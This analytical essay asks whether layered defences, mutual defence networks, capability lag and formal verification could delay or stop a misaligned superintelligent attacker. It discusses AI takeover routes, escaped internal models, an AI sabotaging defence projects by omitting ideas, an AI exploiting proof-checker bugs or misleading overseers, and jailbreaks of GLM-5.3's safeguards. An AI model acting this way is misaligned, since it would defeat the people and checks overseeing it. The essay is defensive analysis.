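These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* for a superintelligence, but they show that the quality of the layers matters far more than the number of attempts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If an attacker's attempts grew at that rate, defenders would have to add one layer a year to keep up if each layer stopped nine attempts in ten, or 22 if each stopped only one in ten.

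Much of the disagreement is about *p*, the chance that an attempt gets past a layer. A barrier that stops half of all human intruders might stop almost no attempts by a superintelligence, and when *p* is close to 1, adding layers barely helps. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's limits are therefore useful even though attackers can go round them, because they are the best candidates for layers where *p* stays low however clever the attacker is. For example, any attacker has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of guessing a random 256-bit key in one try.

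The formula also assumes that layers fail independently. A shared flaw, one weakness that opens all of them at once, breaks that assumption. It might be a bug in the operating system that every layer runs on, or an administrator's account that can switch them all off. Let *q* be the probability that such a flaw exists and the attacker finds it. The chance of at least one breach becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*^*L*)^*N*].

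Adding layers shrinks the part in square brackets towards zero but doesn't change the *q* at the front. With *q* at 1% and *p* at 0.1, eight layers leave a risk of about 2% against a million attempts, while either sixteen or a thousand layers leave 1%. Correlated errors similarly limit how far adding identical monitors to a network can reduce the risk.

Defenders can lower the floor by removing what the layers have in common. Suppose they split the sixteen layers into two groups of eight that share nothing with each other, and each group has its own 1% chance of a flaw that opens all eight layers. The total risk falls from 1% to about 0.03%, because an attacker that opens one group still faces eight working layers in the other.

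A patient attacker will find more shared flaws than a hurried one. If it has a 2% chance each month of finding a flaw that opens every system, the defence has an 89% chance of lasting six months, a 62% chance of lasting two years and a 9% chance of lasting ten. The defence is therefore a pretty good way to delay an attacker by six months, but close to worthless as permanent protection.

### Many attackers, and attackers that learn

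In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) asks what would happen if AI supplied enormous numbers of creative attackers. Today, a worm or a network of hijacked computers repeats the same technique, so its attempts against any one target typically all fail or all succeed, and making more of them adds little to the chance of success. Lohn supposes that AI makes every attempt different, as the *N* in the layered formula requires.

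He first models what he calls a blockade, where defenders rely on at least one layer holding. If five attackers face ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of them gets through is 0.1%. By his formula, keeping the risk at 0.1% takes 25 such layers against a million attackers and 41 against a trillion. He gives every layer the same chance of failing, which is cautious because two layers that each fail half the time protect less well than one that always fails combined with one that never does.

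Under a delay strategy, no layer has to hold. Each one takes the attacker a time τ to overcome, and meanwhile the defenders discover intruders at a rate λ. The chance of getting through all *n* layers undiscovered is

e^(−λτ*n*).

If λτ is 1, defenders take as long on average to find an intruder as the intruder takes to beat one layer. About 21 layers then keep the risk at 0.1% against a million attacks. If attack and defence speed up equally, λτ doesn't change, though faster attackers can fit in more attempts. If only the attacker speeds up, and gets through layers a hundred times faster, the defenders need more than 2,000 layers. Lohn points out that defenders can deliberately slow some things down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and that attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

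The attackers in Lohn's last model are the closest to a superintelligence, because they learn. Once an attacker has beaten a layer, it can get past that layer every time, so it can work through the layers one by one. If there are 15 layers and each attempt on a layer has a 1 in 20 chance of success, an attacker that has to beat them all in a single run needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs, while one that learns needs about 300 attempts. The layers can't keep out an attacker that learns, but they force it to keep trying, and each attempt gives defenders a chance to catch it.

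In Lohn's example, 100,000 of these attackers face the 15 layers, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. When defenders detect an attacker, they remove it and repair whatever it broke. He puts the chance of any breach at under 5%.

That figure is much too low. Lohn uses the average number of attempts an attacker needs, but some attackers get lucky and need far fewer, and with 100,000 attackers the outcome depends on the lucky ones. At each layer, an attempt is as likely to expose the attacker as to break through, so an attacker gets past undetected about half the time. An attacker gets past all 15 layers about once in 32,768 campaigns, so roughly three of the 100,000 succeed. Reducing the risk that any of them succeeds to below 5% takes 21 or 22 layers. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since a few extra layers make up for a huge increase in the number of attackers.

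A layered defence depends on a decent chance of detecting the attacker. An attacker detected in only 1% of its attempts has a five-in-six chance of passing each layer unnoticed. About 6% of its campaigns succeed against 15 layers, and holding off 100,000 such attackers would take about 80 layers.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell each other what they have learned, because defenders might overhear. This is reasonable for rival criminals but not for copies of one superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list the rapid sharing of experience among the advantages of digital minds, and a copy that inherits all its predecessors' discoveries doesn't have to start again from the first layer unless the defenders have repaired it. However, Lohn doesn't account for the way a repair prompted by one attacker also stops every other attacker using the same weakness. A mutual defence network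 exists to spread such repairs, so his model probably underestimates its value. None of his formulas includes a shared flaw, and adding one would give them all the same minimum value.

### Attacks that nobody thought of

Buterin's critics reply that a superintelligence need not choose from his list of disease, software and persuasion. Their argument has three steps:

1. People can prepare only for attacks that they can imagine.
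2. A far better strategist will find attacks that they can't.
3. At least one of those attacks will succeed before anyone can respond.

Some preparations, however, give partial protection even against attacks that the defender hasn't foreseen. A one-time pad protects a message against codebreaking methods that nobody has invented, and a list of permitted actions blocks any action not on it, including those its author never thought of. Stored food and spare generators help in a shortage, whatever caused it.

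A superintelligence would almost certainly come up with surprising attacks, though people disagree about how surprising they would be. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers limited reassurance that humans would understand the ideas behind them. Ancient Greek philosophers already had roughly the right concept of the Earth's shape, a sphere, which Newton refined to an ellipsoid. Superhuman chess programs likewise play mostly by ideas that human experts know. But understanding an attack may not be enough to stop it, since a grandmaster can follow the ideas behind a chess program's moves and still lose every game to it.

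Azulay also uses chess to argue that a better strategist doesn't always win. He says he could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if it started without its queen. Perhaps safeguards could serve as the defenders' extra pieces. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, and it makes the defenders' position look stronger than it is. Stockfish plays as though its opponent will find the best reply, while a real attacker would study the mistakes its opponents tend to make. A chess program also can't gain pieces by waiting, whereas Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* spends its years of peace building robots. Still, he is right that resources can make up for some difference in skill, and a misaligned AI that has just escaped may have very few resources.

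The argument that a weaker defender can't delay a stronger attacker depends on the claim that the attack will succeed before anyone can respond. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says a strategy can be superhuman in two ways: people may be unable to come up with it themselves, or they may be unable to recognise it as dangerous while it is happening. If people only failed to foresee the attack, they can still respond once it starts, and every barrier that slows it gives them more time. They may never respond to an attack they can't recognise, but if it depends on new factories, it still can't finish until those factories are running.

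This objection is very strong against the claim that a weaker defender can stay safe permanently, because an attacker with unlimited time can keep searching until it finds an attack that works. The objection rules out delaying the attacker only if that attack is both quick and hard to recognise.

### One undefended domain

Another objection is called the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, such as disease or hacking, and winning there is enough to take over, then it doesn't matter how strong the defences are in other domains. As stated, the theorem is true by definition. The dispute is over whether such a domain exists.

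Extra domains help the attacker, unlike extra layers, because the attacker needs to succeed in only one. Suppose its chance of success is 0.1% in each of three domains and 20% in a fourth. If it tries all four, its overall chance is about 20.2%. Making the three strong domains perfectly secure would reduce that to 20%, while halving the risk in the weak one would reduce it to about 10.3%.

Lohn's review of cyber conflict lists as a defender's advantage that attackers have to get through all the defences, and as an attacker's advantage that they need only one success. Both can be true because the attacker must beat every layer along any single route, but can choose the route and try more than one.

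Strengthening one front can make another more dangerous. The blog The Course Correct illustrates this with three imaginary countries. Countryland builds impenetrable walls to stop an invasion by Nationplace. Stateground secretly has highly contagious biological weapons, but has never dared to use them because the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's walls remove that fear by containing the disease, so Countryland is now exposed to a biological attack much worse than the invasion it prevented. Nagaraj and Lee's banks face a milder version of this problem when better detection drives attackers towards unmonitored routes.

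The weakest part of the objection is the assumption that an attacker needs to win in only one domain. An attacker that controlled every computer in a country would still need people or robots to keep the power stations running, and in a world with few robots it would have to persuade or coerce a great many people. Many attacks also have to succeed in several domains. Spreading a disease, for example, takes laboratories, materials and usually human help, so defences in software, commerce and persuasion could each obstruct it.

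Some attacks may need to succeed in only one domain, though, and a sufficiently deadly disease is the obvious candidate. This matters as much for delay as for lasting safety, because the attacker will take the fastest route that works. If software defences would hold for two years, physical ones for one year and resistance to persuasion for three weeks, and success in any of the three is enough, the defenders delay the attacker by only three weeks. To get a year, they need every decisive domain to hold for a year, even if they lose in the end.

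### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

The broadest objection is that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent. According to this argument, the attacker would use strategies that weaker defenders can neither anticipate nor recognise. If blocking a strategy takes as much ability as devising it, and only superintelligent agents have that ability, then a network of weaker systems can't stop the attacker. The defenders could try to recruit superintelligent agents, but this would create a new risk, because those agents might join the attacker.

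Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks that reliably closing off a superintelligence's options would require help of superhuman quality, but he doesn't think the help has to come from another superintelligence. People might reach that quality by combining some human work with AI systems that are narrower, less capable or less inclined to pursue their own goals. No member of such a team would be a superintelligence, but together they might do what none could do alone, as engineers do when they design an airliner.

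Blocking an attack can also take less ability than devising one. A short computer program can check a mathematical proof it could never have found, and an ordinary laptop can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, which no intelligence can break. Carlsmith notes that catching bad behaviour while it happens is much easier than finding and fixing every vulnerability in advance. This advantage shrinks when the behaviour looks innocent, and a superintelligence would presumably make sure that it did.

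Carlsmith considers it "extremely challenging" to robustly block a full superintelligence without trustworthy AIs that are better than humans, and he advises a lot of scepticism towards any safety plan that requires doing so. He makes an exception for cases where defence has a large natural advantage. These doubts concern defences that have to hold against everything, but he also says that success isn't all or nothing, because making a takeover harder can change what a superintelligence has reason to attempt, even when some options remain open to it.

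So even if the objection is right and defenders who have only weaker systems can't achieve lasting safety, they can still delay an attacker. Delay needs barriers that take time to overcome and defenders who sometimes notice an intruder, and weaker systems can provide both. Carlsmith himself observes that even if a superintelligence is vastly better than humans at hacking or persuasion, it could still matter a lot how it compares with the combined efforts of AIs that are weaker than it but better than people. In Lohn's terms, a defender that is a little behind faces a somewhat higher *p* and has a somewhat lower detection rate, and can make up for this with more layers. If it is far behind, *p* is close to 1 and the detection rate is close to zero, so no practical number of layers will help.

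## How far behind the attacker can the defenders be?

Buterin claims that the second-strongest AI could protect buildings as fast as the strongest builds factories. This requires the defender to be only slightly behind the attacker. The gap between them is called the capability lag, and it is expressed in months or in measured ability. The defender can be weaker because its job is easier. Early versions of the sensors, lamps and filters already exist, and most of the work is making and installing them. But Buterin doesn't say how far ahead an attacker must be before defence becomes unrealistic.

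### Three months or six

Kokotajlo fears that defenders would lose even with an aligned superintelligence if it were six months behind the attacker, because the attacker could sabotage their preparations or think of a strategy they had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

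Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could become, replies under Kokotajlo's post that a six-month delay "seems fine". Broad physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, and he expects a takeover to take years too.

Which of them is right depends on how long each side needs to build. Suppose the attacker needs *A* months to prepare an attack, the defenders need *D* months to install protection against it, and their lag makes them start *L* months later. The protection is ready first if

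*L* < *A* − *D*.

If the attacker needs 36 months to build a robot army and the defenders need 24 to prepare for it, the defenders can be almost a year behind and still be ready in time. If the attack takes three months of laboratory work and the protection takes 24, they are too late even with no lag. Whether the lag is three months or six changes the outcome only when *A* exceeds *D* by between three and six months. Davidson's reply is therefore a good one for attacks that need a lot of industry, but a weak one for quick attacks. Defenders can also start before they have advanced AI, as they could with air filters today, and then the lag matters much less.

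Kokotajlo also worries that making an AI trustworthy takes time. He expects this work to set a company back by more than three months, so a careful company would probably fall further behind than his own limit allows. Davidson draws a more hopeful conclusion from Buterin's argument. If the world can tolerate a defender that is six months behind, it is in much less danger when only one company solves alignment, even if that company isn't the leader. He also sees a reason not to merge the leading companies into one project, because that would leave no second-strongest AI to defend anyone.

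### What a lag means in ability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is *d*, an attacker that is *L* months ahead has a time horizon longer by a factor of

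2^(*L*/*d*).

With *d* at 3.6, an attacker can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as a defender three months behind can, and about 3.2 times as long as one six months behind. If the attacker can do 32-hour tasks, a defender three months behind can do 18-hour tasks and one six months behind can do 10-hour tasks.

The same lag used to mean less. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months, and at that rate a six-month lag was a factor of only 1.8. If progress speeds up further, the factor grows quickly:

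| Doubling time | Factor for a three-month lag | Factor for a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

Each doubling of the pace squares the factor. Buterin made the same point in his 80,000 Hours interview, where he said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes an ever larger ratio.

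Some acceleration has already happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

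The factors in the table depend only on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% change would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

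However, an attacker with 3.2 times the time horizon isn't 3.2 times as strong. Equal multiples of task length aren't even equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The tasks are also mostly unlike a conflict. METR's main suite is weighted towards work with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those for real work inside two companies, both at an 80% success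 rate. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's real-work horizon had also grown much more slowly than extrapolated. If so, a six-month gap between attacker and defender may amount to less than a factor of 3.2 in the messy work of running or stopping an attack.

Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't be enough to predict who wins, because that depends on what the defender has to do. If blocking an attack takes a two-hour fix, the defender with a 10-hour horizon can probably manage it, and the attacker's 32-hour horizon doesn't help it. If blocking the attack takes 15 hours of skilled work, the defender three months behind has a better than even chance of succeeding, but the one six months behind doesn't. Time horizon also doesn't measure how many copies each side can run, what machines it controls, or who moves first.

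### The lag in late 2026

The lag among the best public models is small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out about six weeks earlier. So the several American companies Kokotajlo refers to are within three months of each other, at least for public models and before any intelligence explosion.

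Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. They matter to mutual defence because a hospital can run one on its own computers and no company can switch it off. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. At METR's doubling time, those lags would be factors of about 1.8 and 3.1.

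Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Among the earlier releases that Raschka lists, the lag at launch ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. An open model's lag grows by a day every day once closed models have passed its score, so a defender who keeps the same model for a year ends up much further behind than the headline figure.

In cybersecurity the gap has been wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That comparison predates the release of Kimi's weights, so it may overstate the current gap. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag for open models of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

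All these figures compare public models, but the attacker in most versions of the argument is an escaped or misused internal one. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Nobody has published how many months ahead of the public models they are. If the gap were three months, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months behind the unreleased frontier, the lag that Kokotajlo thinks would lose the war. The gap may widen, because staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

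Owners then add their own delay. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Replacement standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, already exist and don't share these weaknesses. The companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. So two of the richest software companies in the world, with early warning and a finished replacement, may still need about half a year. A small hospital could take much longer.

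### How long a defence stays useful

Some AI safety writers think that measures like Buterin's would work against AI of roughly human ability but would buy only months or years against a superintelligence that plans and invents at a truly superhuman level. A simple model helps to judge this. Suppose that a defence designed with a given AI holds until the attacker's AI is *m* times as capable as the one that designed it. If the defenders' AI is *L* months behind and installation takes *I* months, then on the day they finish, the attacker is already ahead of the design by a factor of

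2^((*L* + *I*)/*d*).

With a three-month lag, six months of installation and METR's doubling time, *m* must be larger than about 5.7 for the defence to work on the day it is finished. With a six-month lag, it must be larger than about 10. If installation takes two years, these thresholds rise to about 180 and 320. The exact numbers mean little because time horizon is a poor stand-in for capability. But installation time is added to the lag in the exponent and is usually longer, so defenders could gain more by halving the time that upgrades take than by getting access to a model three months newer.

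The model also shows that the sceptics' view assumes nobody replaces a defence before it expires. A defence that lasts a year is a stopgap on its own, but if defenders can install a better one every six months, they may stay protected for as long as *m* remains large enough. An intelligence explosion would break this cycle, because *d* would fall while the time needed to dig up a street or retrain a hospital's staff stayed much the same. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, a three-month lag and six months of installation would put the attacker ahead by a factor of 32.

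Defences that have to recognise a clever plan will probably keep working for months or a few years, or less in a fast intelligence explosion. But some defences, such as the one-time pad, have no such time limit, so the sceptics' case is weak if they mean that every measure stops working once AI passes human level.

### Relying on the leader

If the leading company gets too far ahead, nobody outside it can build an adequate defence. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks there is a good chance of this. The top companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But once AI does most AI research, she argues, a company with a few months' lead could soon have AI vastly more powerful than any of its competitors'. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Police and armed forces would depend on one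 company, and if its AI were loyal to the chief executive, AI systems throughout the government would secretly serve that person.

The arrangement could fail without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo suggests that a misaligned leading AI could run many impressive defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Davidson proposes a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts list a great idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop omitting such ideas. Kokotajlo answers that people rarely agree on what a reasonable list would contain. He says OpenAI, for example, could do more today to prevent concentrated power, and outsiders can't tell whether its failure to do so is sinister or ordinary. Lukas Finnveden thinks the test would have a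 substantial effect if the whole company backed it, and Kokotajlo accepts that this would be a different situation. But he expects the leadership to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

Cotra considers keeping several companies level with each other, but notes that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is interested instead in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to verify both. The sales rule would remove the gap between internal and public models, which may be the largest part of the lag. But according to Mills's sources, many employees think the strongest internal models can't be released safely. A government could let vetted defenders use those models under supervision, though the defenders would then depend on the leader's AI again.

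### Who gains when capable models spread

If capable models are available to everyone, as Buterin wants, a city or a hospital can build defences without the leading company's permission. He says hostility to open models "becomes more risky" on his view, and Kokotajlo agrees. Buterin doesn't conclude from this that publishing the results justifies speeding up frontier AI.

The opposite answer is that a lag protects people when the defenders are ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, attackers could download GLM-5.3, which also builds sophisticated attacks without human help. In Anthropic's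 simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the makers of open models, but it acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for a web browser to work out attacks before the fixes had reached users. Both sides had the same information and could use the same model, but the attacker won because it needed only one working attack, while the defenders had to get an update to about 200 million people. In software, then, making a model widely available tends to help whoever can act on its output first, and for now that is often the attacker.

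In October, the software industry faced a flood of serious vulnerabilities, which some people called "Black October". It led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to reconsider his position. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes security teams as strained but takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now patching. Lambert expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

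This evidence concerns human attackers, who gain a lot from a free model. A superintelligence gains very little from downloading a model weaker than itself, while its potential victims gain a lot. So the case for spreading models is stronger against a superintelligent attacker than against criminals. Still, defenders who are busy with thousands of AI-equipped criminals have less attention for subtler threats, and wider access to capable models may help more groups build a dangerous superintelligence.

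A compromise is to give each model to a chosen group of defenders first and release it more widely once they have made repairs. The head start has to be long enough for updates to reach users, but while it lasts, everyone outside the group falls further behind the frontier. Project Glasswing's partners could search their software with Mythos Preview in the spring, while a small utility that wasn't a partner had to wait for the partners to find its flaws or use a weaker model.

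## Can software and hardware be made secure enough?

A small utility that relies on others to find the flaws in its software is in danger only while there are flaws to find. Buterin expects serious flaws to become rare, and believes that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. Many people, including professionals, think instead that true computer security is a lost cause, and the best anyone can do is patch quickly and deter attackers by being ready to hack them back. If Buterin is right, defenders could much more easily meet his precondition that the attacker can't break into every country's defences and disable them at once.

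### Checking the code before release

Today, developers release programs with flaws, and attackers and defenders race to find them. Buterin accepts that in the short term, a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws if only the attacker had it. But if everyone has strong tools for finding bugs and proving code correct, developers can run them before each release and fix the bugs they find. An attacker with the same tools would then find nothing new. He also points to better ways of isolating programs from each other, and to a long decline in bugs per thousand lines of code among developers who use the best techniques, though an AI tool compiled those figures.

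The argument is convincing when both sides have equally good tools, but mutual defence is meant for defenders whose AI is weaker than the attacker's. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the developer's AI finds 99% of them, leaving ten. An attacker's AI that finds 99.9% of flaws will probably find all ten, and it may need only one. Better bug-finding helps a weaker defender, but it tends to leave the flaws that only a stronger AI can find. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has looked for. For a weaker defender, Buterin's endgame therefore depends more on proof than on bug-finding.

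Buterin expects bugs to survive in two cases. First, what people want is complicated, so a program can do exactly what its developers wrote down and still not do what they meant. Second, where code isn't critical to security, companies will probably use better tools to add features or cut costs, and put up with the bugs. He argues that neither exception applies to whether an attacker can "gain root access to the thing keeping us alive", where root access means complete control of a computer.

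He is mostly right, but there are more exceptions than he acknowledges. A hospital's visitor-booking page becomes critical if someone connects it to the same network as the ventilators. Even a simple-sounding rule like "No outsider may control the ventilators" requires the hospital to decide whether the manufacturer's engineer counts as an outsider, and what should happen if an attacker is using the engineer's account.

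Buterin also argues that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write code free of such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible. In the race ending, however, those copies work for the attacker, so the argument doesn't show that the defenders would ever get the code.

### How a proof works, and what it leaves out

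Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Take a hospital pump that must never deliver more than 50 millilitres of a drug per hour. A nurse requests a rate *r*, and the program sets the pump to

*f*(*r*) = *r* if *r* ≤ 50, and *f*(*r*) = 50 otherwise.

The engineer first writes a specification, the property to prove, which here is that *f*(*r*) ≤ 50 for every *r*. The engineer also needs a model, an exact description of what each instruction does when the computer runs it. The proof has two cases. If *r* is at most 50, the pump runs at *r*, and if *r* is more than 50, it runs at 50. There are no other cases, so the property always holds. Finally, a program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

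Testing can't give the same assurance for most programs. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to finish.

The pump can still kill someone. A program that always sets the rate to zero also satisfies the specification, but it gives the patient no medicine. The limit may be wrong, since 50 millilitres could be a fatal rate for a baby. The model assumes that the motor turns at the speed the program sets and that the chip follows its instructions, which a worn-out or sabotaged chip may not do. A technician can also connect the pump to the wrong patient, or be tricked by an attacker's email into installing a different program that nobody has verified.

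### The proofs of October 2026

For decades, formal verification cost too much for almost any ordinary program. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a system with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

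Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far cheaper way to verify software, which the company developed with a firm called Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that other programs use. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude turned the existing tests into specifications and proved that the compiled test programs would pass on every input up to a certain size.

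EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

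The new proofs establish much less than seL4's, so comparing them with its 20 person-years of work makes them look more impressive than they are. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Even if a library never crashes, it can still give wrong answers or accept a forged signature. The new proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. Claude did prove that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method follows its published standard, which is closer to the seL4 result and is also reported by OpenNET.

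Memory errors were still a sensible place to start. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, they cause most security vulnerabilities. The rule that a program must never touch memory outside the space it was given is also the same for every program, so nobody has to work out what a particular hospital wants. Buterin's exception about complicated human intentions therefore hardly applies to these flaws.

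Another limit, which is already weakening, is that Anthropic and Theorem modelled RISC-V, a chip design with simple instructions, while most servers run on the much messier x86. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Zellic and V12 believe to be the first published proof covering a complete run of an x86 program under Linux. Both projects work on the compiled program, which is what the chip runs. A proof about the programmer's code can fail if the compiler, which translates that code for the chip, has a bug.

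The hard part now is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with specifications, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes a similar complaint. He is very optimistic about formal verification, but being told that a system is formally verified gives him little confidence in it, because people mean so many different things by the phrase. A grid operator, for example, would have to specify every command a substation may accept, including in emergencies that have never happened. If it left one out, the verified system could refuse a command needed to prevent a blackout.

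Hardware is further behind than software. Buterin wants manufacturers to design the production of critical chips around verification from the start, and mentions IRIS, a project that aims to make hardware easier to verify. AI can already help prove things about a chip's design, but such a proof doesn't show that the factory built that design, so somebody has to inspect the finished chips or supervise the factory. Hardware also takes longer to replace, since a hospital can't change the chips in all its equipment overnight, as AI can rewrite a program.

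### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof, because a proof checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, since the checker will reject any invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, and Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get a bad proof past it.

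This matters for mutual defence because the defenders may have no strong AI that they fully trust. Kokotajlo worries that a misaligned AI would neglect the defences that could stop it, and Abram Demski, replying under his post, adds that it might produce poor versions of them. Proofs guard against the poor versions. An untrustworthy AI can still refuse the work or deliberately work slowly, but it can't pass off bad code as proved unless the checker or the specification is faulty.

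Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks it would manage even that. He expects a superintelligence that people ask for verifiable tools to supply tools that exploit bugs in the proof checker, or bugs in human minds that lead people to misunderstand what the tools do. Defenders can make the attack on checkers much harder by running each proof through several checkers written by separate teams, since a false proof would have to pass all of them. Misunderstanding is the more serious worry. People can guard against it by writing the specification themselves and keeping it short, as with the pump's one-line specification. But the rules for a national grid would fill volumes, and a superintelligence that helped draft them would have many places to leave a gap that looks harmless.

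### Do stronger attackers keep an advantage?

Lohn's review of cyber conflict collects nine arguments that attackers have a natural advantage and nine that defenders do. It then considers how each might change as AI improves from today's level to expert ability, then to the hard limits, and finally to breaking those limits. Lohn finds the subject too complex for one answer, and expects AI to strengthen some advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. Scholars lean towards the view that attackers have had the advantage so far, but there is no consensus, and Lohn notes that Russia's cyber operations played a limited role in its invasion of Ukraine.

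This is less evasive than it sounds, because the items on his lists depend on different things. Defenders choose the layout of their own networks and can observe everything that happens inside them. Those advantages should survive against a superhuman attacker, and proofs would strengthen the first by ruling out whole classes of flaw. But attackers can choose when to strike, while defenders have to keep services running and get changes approved. AI doesn't remove those handicaps, since a hospital can't switch off its ventilators to install a fix, even if AI can write the fix in minutes.

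The answer probably depends more on the defender than on whether the attacker is expert or superhuman. A software company may remove much of the attacker's advantage if it can rebuild its products with proofs that they are secure, but a water company running thirty-year-old equipment will not. Lohn observes that critical infrastructure systems are so varied and numerous that defending them all well is difficult.

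### Software that nobody patches

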